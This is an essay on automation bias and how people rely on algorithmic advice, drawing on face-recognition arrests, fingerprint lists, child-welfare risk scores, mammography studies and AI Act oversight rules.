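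Face-recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs and returns the closest matches. In January 2025, The Washington Post reported on records from 23 American police departments. In 15 of them, officers had arrested people after a software match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of these departments had rules requiring officers to corroborate a match. The newspaper counted at least eight people in the United States whom police had wrongfully arrested after a false match.

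The New York Times described another case in August 2025. New York police had arrested Trevis Williams that April after a woman reported that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. Williams was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone's location data put him miles away at the time. He spent more than two days in jail, and the charges were later dismissed.

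These arrests look like commission errors. In the New York case, the police did seem to have confirmation, because the woman had picked Williams out of a set of photographs. But software that searches for faces resembling the culprit's will tend to find people whom a witness could also mistake for him.

Large databases make this worse. If one innocent person in 100,000 looks enough like the culprit for the software to match the two, a database of a million photographs will contain about ten such people. The witness's choice and the software's match then rest largely on the same resemblance. Officers who treat them as independent evidence make much the same mistake as the radiologists who counted the evidence in one X-ray twice.

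Selective adherence does not obviously explain the arrests. The Dutch officers could compare the advice with their own view, but detectives often run a face search because they have no suspect. The software then supplies their first theory of the case, and they may look for evidence that fits it.

The known cases cannot show how often this happens. They came to light because someone discovered the error, and other defendants may never learn that the police used face recognition. The known cases also don't show how many false matches officers checked and correctly rejected.

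### The order of a fingerprint list

Fingerprint examiners also work from a list of candidates. A computer compares a print from a crime scene with a database and ranks the most similar prints, but the examiner decides whether any of them match. In an experiment published in 2012, Itiel Dror and three co-authors gave 23 examiners 3,680 such lists as part of their normal casework. Each list had 15 candidates, and the researchers varied the position of the true match.

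The true match's position on the list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive. When examiners wrongly declared a match, the print they chose was more likely to be near the top of the list. They made these errors even when the true match was further down the same list.

The examiners had presumably learned from experience that true matches usually appear near the top of the list, so the order acted as a form of advice even though nobody had told them that the first candidate was the right one. Looking there first saves time and does no harm. But if a high rank makes an examiner readier to see a match, that is a problem, because the computer based the ranking on the same prints that the examiner is comparing, and so the rank is not independent evidence.

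A print can mislead examiners even when it isn't at the top of the list that a database search returns. In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to a print from the Madrid train bombings. His print was fourth on a list of 20 candidates. It was unusually similar to the one from Madrid, and a search of a very large database is likely to find such coincidences.

Laboratories could shuffle the list before examiners see it. That would remove the effect of the order, but examiners would lose a guide to where the match probably is and might need more time. Shuffling would not protect them from a close but false match such as Mayfield's.

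### When a child-welfare tool showed the wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave hotline caseworkers wrong scores while they were making real decisions about children. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses the fault to study how caseworkers respond to real errors, which it would be unethical to introduce deliberately.

The staff decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. From August 2016, a tool gave them a score from 1 to 20, based on county records of the family's earlier contact with welfare services, the courts and other agencies. The tool marked a case for mandatory investigation if it predicted a very high risk that the county would have to remove a child from home. Staff could still close such a case if a supervisor approved.

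The fault caused the tool to read some records as zero. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from the proper data and compared them with the scores staff had seen in a sample of 11,802 reports.

Staff investigated 66 percent of all the cases that the tool had marked as mandatory, and 57 percent of those it had marked by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others.

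Staff investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after the tool arrived, but they chose different ones afterwards, so they had not simply ignored it. Among cases that the correct score would have marked as mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent. Oddly, that share hardly depended on the score they actually saw. Perhaps they had learned from the tool which details in the records mattered, or perhaps the cases with understated scores were unusually easy to recognise.

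The staff could hear the caller's account and look up the original records, so they could see a family history that the tool had counted as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, but they cannot tell from their data.

This natural experiment can't fully show whether staff chose well, because the corrected score is only what the tool should have displayed and can be wrong about a child. Some evidence suggests that they did. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those with understated scores and for 15 percent of the rest. However, nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the cases that staff closed.

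The 57 percent figure also doesn't show that the mistaken flag caused those investigations. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not reconstruct the faulty scores for the period before the tool, so they had no record of how staff treated similar cases without it. Some of those families may have needed an investigation for reasons the tool did not measure.

### Workload, penalties, information and blame

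Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) propose in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* that whether police rely appropriately on AI depends on the person, the task and the organisation, as well as the quality of the system's explanations. The table compares four of these jobs on conditions that could affect reliance.

| | Workload | Cost of departing from the advice | Other information | Who answers for a mistake |
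|---|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén | Officers reportedly defer more when busy | Raising the level creates work, and lowering it is forbidden | The woman's account, witnesses, police records | Unclear, according to Eticas |
| Face recognition | Varies by department | The crime may remain unsolved | Alibis, phone data, physical descriptions | The police may face a lawsuit, but the suspect goes to jail first |
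| Fingerprint lists | 15 comparisons per list in the 2012 experiment | No formal penalty | The prints themselves | The examiner may have to defend the result in court |
| Child-welfare hotline | The county investigates as many cases as its resources allow | A supervisor must approve closing the highest-risk cases | The call and the original records | The supervisor shares responsibility for those closures |

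Hotline staff closed about a third of the cases marked as mandatory, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. Spanish officers apparently raised VioGén's level in only about one case in 20, but that does not make them more deferential than the hotline staff. VioGén's level already reflects the officer's own answers about the woman's situation. The hotline score came from databases and left out what the caller had said, so the hotline staff had more information to add.

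Other information helps only if people use it. Hotline staff heard the call as a normal part of the job, but a detective has to go and check an alibi. That takes time and may seem unnecessary once a witness has picked out the person the software suggested.

Kazim and Tomlinson cite evidence that people may rely too much on automation when a task demands too little of them as well as when it demands too much. They also report that people may check more closely when an omission would have serious consequences.

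Accountability made students in the aviation experiments more careful, but people in these jobs, like judges, are often blamed more for one kind of mistake than the other. If a child dies after the hotline has closed a case, the public may demand to know who closed it, whereas an unnecessary investigation rarely attracts much attention. This could help explain why staff corrected low scores more readily than high ones. A study cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found a different pattern among Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

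De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a more detailed explanation, showing hotline staff the data behind each score, could have exposed the fault but could also have discouraged them from opening the original records. A county could test this by showing the data to a random half of its staff and recording how often each group opens those records.

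## Do laboratory results hold in the same profession's daily work?

The software fault in Allegheny County let researchers see how people handled wrong scores in real cases. Usually they have to plant the errors in an experiment, where participants know that a wrong answer will harm nobody. Breast screening is a good way to test how much the experimental setting matters. Hospitals keep both the mammograms and the original decisions, so researchers can show radiologists the same images again in a laboratory and compare the new decisions with the original ones.

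### The same mammograms, read twice

In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues asked nine experienced radiologists to re-read screening mammograms they had once read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. Both sets were "enriched", which usually means containing far more cancers than ordinary screening does. On average, the radiologists made significantly better decisions in the clinic than in the laboratory about which women to recall for further tests, and results varied less from one radiologist to another in the clinic.

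The study is relevant to experiments on automated advice, although it did not test such advice itself. If working in a laboratory makes professionals perform worse without software, it may also make them depend more on software when they have it.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, reached a more reassuring result in Australia. Ten expert readers each re-read about 200 examinations from their own past work. Agreement between the original and the test decisions was 0.69 to 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Five other experts who read one set twice under identical conditions reached only 0.77, so much of the disagreement came from readers' ordinary inconsistency. Moving readers from their usual workplace to a laboratory made no clear difference. Agreement was lowest when the researchers withheld the women's earlier mammograms.

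These readers tended to catch more cancers in the test than in the clinic. Soh and colleagues suggest that two earlier studies found the reverse because computer-aided detection or extra images had been available only in the clinic, which might also explain Gur's result. A weakness of their own design is that it fixed clinical detection at 50 percent, because a full test set contained ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the same reader had missed. A reader who normally catches most cancers would probably exceed that rate on a second reading in any setting.

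Even when a test accurately reflects average performance at work, it may be a poor predictor of individual performance. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, gave 83 American radiologists sets of about 110 mammograms. They caught 72 to 83 percent of the cancers, depending on the set, almost exactly what radiologists had caught when they first read the same images in practice. But the radiologists who did best on a test often did not do best at work. The correlation between the share of cancers each radiologist caught on the test and at work was 0.46 for harder sets with 15 cancers, and close to zero for sets with 30. Chance explains some of this, because the clinical figures for the main comparison were based on an average of only 26 cancers per radiologist.

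### Rare cancers and rare software errors

Three or four women in every 1,000 screened in North America have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In a standard laboratory search task, the target is present half the time. People miss far more targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searching images missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in 100 did.

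Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the same effect among professionals. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists, under fictitious names and slowly enough to keep cancer prevalence at about 1 percent. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one laboratory session. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed.

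People who rarely find a target tend to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report one. Wanting more evidence is often sensible. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a faint shadow is 50 times as common in women with cancer as in healthy women. If half the women in a set have cancer, a woman with that shadow has a 98 percent chance of having it. If four in 1,000 have cancer, her chance is

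(0.004 × 50) / (0.004 × 50 + 0.996 × 1) = 0.17.

A radiologist could reasonably treat the same image differently in the two settings.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found a similar shift in Sweden, using mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. In the original screening, radiologists had recalled 61 percent of the women with cancer and 2 percent of the healthy women. When radiologists in the study read the same images as a single set, they recalled 81 percent of the women with cancer and 33 percent of the healthy women. They also lacked earlier images and medical histories, so the higher share of cancers may not fully explain the difference.

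A screening service could not keep recalling women at the laboratory rate. Among 10,000 women of whom 40 have cancer, a service with the original rates would find about 24 cancers and recall about 200 healthy women. With the laboratory rates, it would find about 32 cancers and recall almost 3,300 healthy women.

The shift apparently occurred just because the radiologists needed less evidence before they recalled someone. It doesn't show that they became better or worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory work by Gur's group in which a change in prevalence left the AUC unchanged, so prevalence can't easily explain why Gur's radiologists performed better overall in the clinic.

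The laboratory setting can, however, change what automated advice appears to do. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also gave their readers a commercial AI system, with its threshold set to match radiologists in ordinary screening. With the AI, the readers recalled far fewer healthy women (14 percent), but also fewer women with cancer (75 percent instead of 81). On its own, the AI flagged 69 percent of the cancers, fewer than the study's readers flagged without help (84 percent) but more than the original screeners did (64 percent). If radiologists drift towards the AI's level, as Al-Bazzaz and colleagues conclude, the same advice could make them miss more cancers in the laboratory and fewer in the clinic.

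A large trial in ordinary Swedish screening fits that idea but can't confirm it. Sánchez reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and was equally good at clearing healthy women. The trial measured the AI's net effect, so it does not show how radiologists responded when the AI was wrong, which experiments with planted errors do test.

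Users also have to find the software's mistakes, and experimenters often make these mistakes common, as Dratsch and colleagues did with mammograms. This is practical, because a researcher whose tool errs once in 100 cases needs 1,000 readings to observe ten errors. But frequent errors may put participants on their guard. Suppose a tool is wrong in 30 percent of laboratory cases and participants follow 40 percent of its errors, while in practice it is wrong in 3 percent of cases and staff follow 60 percent. Participants would then follow 12 errors per 100 cases in the laboratory, and staff would follow 1.8 per 100 at work. The experiment would understate how readily staff follow an error and greatly overstate how often they do so.

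### Who takes part, and in what tasks

Most research on AI advice does not involve professionals. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed more than 80 studies of people making decisions with AI. The tasks ranged from diagnosing disease and approving loans to choosing medicines for imaginary aliens. Many of the tasks require expertise, but the participants were seldom experts. The most common legal task was predicting reoffending. Lai and colleagues think researchers often choose a task because a public dataset exists for it. They found relatively little research on hiring, for example, despite public concern about AI in that field.

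A newer, narrower review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), examined 22 experiments that measured whether people follow correct AI advice and reject wrong advice. Lay people or online workers took part in 20 of them, and seven used simulated AI. In 20, participants could give their own answer before they saw the advice. Answering first makes reliance easier to measure, but judges often receive an algorithm's score together with the case file.

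Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 studies of people working in teams with AI. Gaming, aviation, the military, emergency response and healthcare each accounted for a substantial share of the studies, but they do not single out courts. They see a move towards applied settings since 2020, but still call for studies that follow teams over time and in their workplaces.

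Using lay participants distorts a result if experience changes how people respond to advice. In the brain-aneurysm study, false AI markings misled inexperienced readers but had no visible effect on very experienced ones, so testing only students would have made everyone seem vulnerable.

Errors planted in a simulated AI may not resemble real ones. The readers in Al-Bazzaz's study used a real product. After seeing its output, they withdrew 168 of their earlier warnings, 57 of them about women who had cancer. Some of these withdrawals would have happened without AI, since readers often change their minds on a second reading. Nearly all the withdrawals involved images that the reader had rated as only mildly suspicious. An experimenter who scatters errors at random will put some beside obvious tumours, where radiologists would probably ignore them.

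Experiments are also short. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time. A session of an hour or two can't show a judge losing interest in a score over several years, as judges in Virginia may have done, or a doctor losing a skill. In one colonoscopy study that Sánchez describes, doctors' detection rate for adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after they began using AI routinely. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the fall.

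Finally, errors in an experiment have no consequences. When readers in the Swedish study recalled a healthy woman, nobody had to wait anxiously for a biopsy, which may be another reason they recalled healthy women so often. Lai and colleagues cite the argument that researchers can study trust properly only when the person has something to lose. But higher stakes don't guarantee better performance. Evans and colleagues expected radiologists to be more motivated when they believed the patients were real, but the radiologists missed more cancers in that setting.

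### Instant feedback and tidy case files

In a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, 400 online participants each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predicted whether they would reoffend. The participants were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the risk-assessment software COMPAS. But unlike judges, the participants learned immediately after each prediction whether it had been correct.

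Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with 645 online participants and gave feedback to only some of them. On the original data, accuracy was 64 percent with feedback and 62 percent without, so feedback probably raised the original result only slightly. But when participants predicted rearrest for a violent crime, which happened to only 11 percent of defendants, accuracy was 83 percent with feedback and 60 percent without. COMPAS scored 89 percent, about the same as predicting that nobody would be rearrested. The researchers repeatedly told participants how rare such rearrests were, but those without feedback still greatly overestimated the risk.

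An artificial feature can therefore have almost no effect on the results in one version of a task and a decisive effect in another. Comparing the two conditions on the original data alone would have suggested that feedback hardly matters.

Dressel and Farid had also given participants only a few facts about each defendant, such as age, current charge and number of earlier offences. Lin and colleagues added ten more, including employment and drug use. The extra facts helped statistical models rank defendants by risk but barely helped people. In one dataset, the half of offenders that participants rated riskiest included 58 percent of those who later returned to prison, hardly better than the 50 percent expected from chance. The half that a statistical model rated riskiest included 80 percent. Even these fuller descriptions were tidier than a court file, because every fact in them was relevant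 and none contradicted another.

Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested these results. Lin's participants were also lay people, so the experiment doesn't show how well judges predict. But it suggests that studies with instant feedback and short case files can make a risk score look less useful than it would be in court.

### Randomising advice in college admissions

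In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) found an ethical way to vary automated advice during a real admissions season at a selective American university. They built two models that predicted admission about equally well from the same kinds of information but were trained on slightly different past data. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10, and their scores differed on 14,305 of the 19,545 applications, by about two points on average. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

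The officers saw either the higher or the lower of an applicant's two scores, chosen at random, and neither score came from a model known to be worse. The officers were experienced staff making real decisions, with all the usual essays, letters and institutional priorities to consider.

Showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out effects larger than about one point. But only about 4 percent of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score, so a one-point increase would improve their chances by a quarter. The experiment therefore does not rule out an effect that applicants would care about.

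The effect may have been small because the officers paid little attention to the scores, or because they took them seriously but ignored small differences. Lee and colleagues can't tell which. The university had also presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, not as a recommendation.

The method could also work in courts. Pretrial experiments in Wisconsin and Utah randomised whether a judge saw a score. A court with two equally accurate instruments could randomise which score the judge saw, to measure how much a few points on a scale affect someone's liberty. This would not reveal over-reliance, because the experiment would not show which score was right.

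### Carrying a result to a different group

The admissions estimate is a weighted average of two effects: 0.29 points where the first model gave the higher score and 0.56 where the second did. Each group made up about half of the disagreements. Researchers can correct an experiment's result for a different mix of people or a different amount of time pressure by weighting the effect in each group by that group's share of the target setting.

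Suppose novices follow 60 percent of a tool's wrong recommendations and experts follow 20 percent. In an experiment where 80 percent of participants are novices, the average is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52 percent. In a hospital where only 10 percent of staff are novices, the expected average is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 20 = 24 percent, so the experiment's average would overstate the hospital's rate by more than a factor of two.

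The corrected figure is less certain than the original. If the experiment had 100 participants who each saw one wrong recommendation, only 20 of them were experts, and the hospital's figure depends mostly on those 20. A rough 95 percent confidence interval would run from 8 to 40 percent.

Reweighting an experiment's results to fit a hospital works only if the experiment included every group that matters and each group responds to the tool in the hospital as it did in the experiment. The tool must therefore make similar errors at a similar rate, and users must have a similar chance of noticing them. Reweighting by experience isn't enough if tired staff follow more wrong advice and everyone in the experiment was rested.

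Within one profession, researchers can sometimes meet these conditions or at least check them. A hospital knows how many junior doctors it employs and can test some of them at the end of a night shift. The conditions often fail across professions. A sample of pilots and students contains no judges, so reweighting it cannot produce a figure for judges. Using experienced pilots in place of experienced judges assumes that the two groups behave alike, which is what the researcher wants to find out. If experts followed 35 percent of wrong recommendations under court conditions instead of 20 percent, a workforce with 10 percent novices would follow 37.5 percent, not 24 percent.

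### Why artificial experiments are still useful

Causes are hard to isolate in realistic studies. Evans and colleagues wanted to change only prevalence, but they could not do so with professionals. Radiologists would have noticed if half the women in a real clinic had suddenly had cancer. To test 1 percent prevalence in a laboratory, the radiologists would have had to read thousands of normal mammograms. The study's comparison between clinic and laboratory therefore mixed the effect of prevalence with every other difference between the two settings.

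Simple search tasks don't have this problem. When Wolfe's team made the target rarer and changed nothing else, misses rose from 7 to 30 percent. In the later study, radiologists' misses rose from 12 to 30 percent. The close match is partly luck, but results from a task that little resembled hospital work had correctly predicted that radiologists would miss more cancers at work. The experiment also makes prevalence a more convincing explanation for those misses than the hospital data could on their own. Lai and colleagues also say that artificial tasks let researchers control confounding factors, but they warn that the results may not carry over to real uses.

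Findings from a field study may not generalise to other workplaces either. Lee and colleagues say that officers might respond very differently where an institution ties scores closely to decisions or rewards staff for following them. Tools also vary between workplaces. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system in clinical use that reached an AUC of only 0.63 in an independent check. If doctors learned to ignore that system, we could infer little from this about how doctors treat a good one.

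Some study designs test people during their ordinary work, using cases whose right answer is known. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely insert test cases into the screening workload to measure how many cancers their radiologists miss. With the radiologists' consent, a hospital could add wrong AI markings to some of those cases and measure how often the markings mislead them, without putting any patient at risk.

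## How can generalising too far mislead design and law?

Hospitals, courts and lawmakers often have to decide about a tool before anyone has tested it where it will be used, so they rely on evidence from other settings. Researchers have since measured the results of one such decision in breast screening.

### Computer-aided detection in American screening

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to review. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) describe the early supporting studies as laboratory tests of how well it marked cancers on selected mammograms. A good result on such a test does not mean that women will benefit, because a mark helps only if the radiologist would otherwise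 have missed the cancer and takes the mark seriously. The radiologist must also dismiss the many marks on healthy tissue.

Laboratory tests that included radiologists had more mixed results. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms that had been read as normal at screening. In 31 cases, the woman had developed cancer before her next screening. With CAD, the radiologists flagged 42 percent of the cancers instead of 32 percent, but they also recalled 24 percent of the healthy women instead of 17 percent. About a quarter of the women in this set had cancer, compared with four in 1,000 in ordinary screening. At that lower rate, the same changes would mean about 175 extra recalls of healthy women for each extra cancer found.

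CAD had been approved by 2001, but radiologists used it for less than 5 percent of American screening mammograms that year. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74 percent of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD cost the health system more than $400 million a year.

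In 2007, Joshua Fenton and several co-authors published a large study of CAD in ordinary practice, covering 222,135 women at 43 centres in three states. Seven of the centres adopted CAD during the study. Lehman and colleagues later examined 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists. The table gives the main results of both studies.

| | Fenton, seven centres before CAD | Fenton, same centres after CAD | Lehman, without CAD | Lehman, with CAD |
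|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers flagged | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Share of healthy women cleared | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

At the seven centres in Fenton's study, biopsies rose by a fifth after CAD arrived. The share of cancers flagged also rose, but only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, so that increase could easily be due to chance. CAD made nearly 2,000 false marks for every mark on a cancer. Fenton's team estimated that it caused about 157 extra recalls for each additional cancer found, close to the 175 calculated from the laboratory experiment. The match is partly luck, but a simple correction for the rarity of cancer would have made the laboratory result a much better guide.

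Lehman and colleagues found no benefit from CAD on any measure, even after leaving out each radiologist's first year with it. Among 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, the share of cancers flagged was 83.3 percent with it and 89.6 percent without it. The researchers advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup, and radiologists may have used CAD more for difficult cases.

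The extra false alarms that Fenton found had disappeared in the later data, although *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a 2011 follow-up in which CAD still increased recalls without finding more cancers. The false alarms may have disappeared because radiologists gradually learned to dismiss the marks, or because digital images replaced film. A hospital that read only the 2007 study might have trained its radiologists to ignore more marks, which could have made matters worse if their later problem was missing cancers.

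In a 2015 commentary reported by MDedge, Fenton called on Congress to end Medicare coverage of CAD. He also argued against broad investment in new medical technologies until large studies had shown that they work in practice and are worth their cost.

### Newer AI in a different workflow

Such studies now exist for newer screening software. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results of MASAI, the large Swedish trial described earlier, which compared AI-supported screening with standard reading by two radiologists.

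The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to test whether the rate with AI was no more than 20 percent worse. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met that target. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the counts were 82 with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced "fewer missed cancer cases".

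AI-supported screening caught a larger share of cancers, 80.5 percent compared with 73.8 percent, with no increase in false alarms. It found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm.

These results are much better than those for CAD, but MASAI changed more than the software. The AI gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. It also marked suspicious findings, as CAD had done. This approach cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, according to Lund University. The trial tested all these changes together, so nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from better software, the risk scores or the marks. An American hospital where one radiologist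 reads each mammogram has no second reading to save. If it bought the same software just for the marks, it could not assume it would get the Swedish results.

An older English trial suggests that the workflow matters even when the software is weak. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) compared one reader using CAD with two readers without it, among 31,057 women. The two arrangements found almost the same share of cancers, though the single reader with CAD recalled slightly more women. CAD could therefore be worth using in place of a second reader, even though it had no measurable benefit in American practice.

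England is now running its own trial of newer AI tools for breast cancer screening. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the £10 million programme, launched in November, will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

### A remedy for the wrong fault

Designers also generalise when they choose a remedy. If they believe people defer too much to automation, they may make users stop and think before accepting its advice. Whether this helps depends on how those users treated the advice before.

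Suppose that a tool and its users disagree in 1,000 cases, that the tool is right in 700 of them and that the users' own answer is right in the other 300. The number of correct decisions is then

700 × share of right advice followed + 300 × share of wrong advice rejected.

The table compares two invented groups, with and without a forced pause.

| Users | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
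|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliant | 90% | 90% | 660 |
| Over-reliant, with a pause | 80% | 40% | 740 |
| Averse | 30% | 20% | 450 |
| Averse, with a pause | 15% | 10% | 375 |

The pause helps the over-reliant users because they use it to check the advice. They lose 70 correct decisions by rejecting more good advice but gain 150 by rejecting more bad advice. The averse users spend the pause finding more reasons to trust themselves, so they lose 105 correct decisions and gain only 30.

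In a hospital with equal numbers of both kinds of user, a trial of the pause would show almost no average effect, even though the pause helped half the staff and harmed the other half. Researchers therefore have to report results for the two groups separately, which requires knowing how each person used advice before the trial.

Whether the pause helps also depends on the tool's accuracy. If the tool were right in 950 of the 1,000 disagreements and the over-reliant users responded in the same way, they would make 860 correct decisions without the pause and 790 with it. A pause that helped when a hospital introduced it could therefore become harmful after a software update made the tool more accurate, unless following wrong advice does far more damage than rejecting right advice.

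The example also shows why less reliance is a poor goal. Users who cannot tell right advice from wrong do best by always following this tool, which would give them 700 correct decisions. The over-reliant users exceed 700 only because the pause makes them better at telling right advice from wrong.

### Three options for a reliable but imperfect tool

In their 2019 article, Zerilli and his co-authors conclude that training cannot eliminate complacency, so designers of high-stakes systems must work around it. They offer three options: use a tool so obviously imperfect that people stay alert, give the person and the machine separate parts of the task, or wait until the tool is nearly perfect and "better than human". These options depend on cockpit evidence to very different degrees.

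The case for using a plainly imperfect tool depends most heavily on generalising across fields. Zerilli and his co-authors argue that a weak tool can still add something, for instance by finding patterns in more records than a judge could ever read, and that its weakness will keep the judge engaged. They do not suggest making good tools worse. The evidence that weakness keeps people engaged comes mainly from monitoring experiments, and even there, software that missed nearly half of all malfunctions could produce complacency. Medical students also followed most false alarms from prescribing software that was often wrong.

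The article also recommends looking into "catch trials", in which a system makes deliberate errors to keep its operators attentive. These are easy to run in a simulator, but in a live court they would mean giving a judge a false score about a real defendant.

The recommendation to divide the task between people and machines depends less on evidence from aviation. Agarwal and colleagues made a similar recommendation after their experiment with radiologists. The 2019 article uses the example of New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which processes about two million injury claims a year and accepts about 96 percent of them. The corporation planned software that could approve straightforward claims but not decline any, and that would pass all other claims to staff. This meant that no claimant could lose compensation through an employee deferring to a machine's refusal. Staff might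 still see every claim the software passed on as doubtful, so the corporation would need to check whether they treated those claims fairly.

A court could copy this design by releasing some low-risk defendants automatically and leaving the rest to judges. It would be harder to give the prediction to the software and the value judgement to the judge, because judges learn things at the hearing that are also relevant to the prediction.

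The case for waiting until a tool is nearly perfect rests more on arithmetic than on psychology, because it does little harm to stop checking a tool that hardly ever errs. But a tool can be better than humans without being nearly perfect. The article cites software that predicted 75 percent of US Supreme Court rulings correctly, against 60 percent for legal experts. Predicting how a court will rule also doesn't show how it should rule. For bail decisions, selective labels make it hard even to compare a tool with humans.

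### Warnings in European and American law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must supply these systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on their output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions.

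The duty covers uses that affect fundamental rights, including some in education, asylum and criminal proceedings, as well as AI in certain regulated products. The Commission estimated that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems would count as high-risk. Under the Act's original timetable, most of these duties would start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. There is therefore little experience of how Article 14 works in practice.

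Laux and Ruschemeier found little in the Act's history to explain why lawmakers singled out automation bias. An opinion of the European Parliament mentioned experiments showing that people may trust AI more than their own judgement, but lawmakers left this out of the final recitals. Laux and Ruschemeier describe automation bias as an old phenomenon, well documented in fields such as aviation.

They also argue that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. Only the provider has to enable awareness of automation bias, although the organisation that uses the system must appoint competent overseers. The bias arises in that organisation, and its causes include workload, motivation and management as well as design. A company that sells diagnostic software can put a warning in the manual, but it can't hire more radiologists to reduce a hospital's workload.

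Enforcement would also be difficult. To prove that an official over-relied on a system, a regulator would often need to know what the right decision was. For a disputed asylum claim, there may be no agreed answer.

Awareness is also a weak remedy. In Skitka's flight task, teaching students about automation errors and requiring them to check reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A warning about over-reliance could do harm when users already reject too much good advice, as the pause does in the invented example. However, the Act refers only to a "possible" tendency, and under Article 14 overseers should also understand a system's capacities and limitations, which could correct aversion as well as over-reliance.

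Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards that will accompany the Act refer to the current state of research. A standard for radiology software could then draw on studies of radiologists, and the standard would be easier to revise than the Act itself.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores at sentencing, but barred them from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required several written warnings in the reports that contain the scores, including that the developer keeps its method secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had questioned whether it rates minority offenders as riskier than it should.

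These are good reasons to give the scores less weight in general, but they don't help a judge work out which scores are wrong. A judge who took them seriously might discount every score by the same amount, rejecting right and wrong advice alike. Zerilli and his co-authors doubted that such warnings would work, though they called it an open question. Nobody had shown that Wisconsin's judges were over-relying on COMPAS. The court still had legal reasons to act, since a defendant can object to a secret method however the judge uses it.

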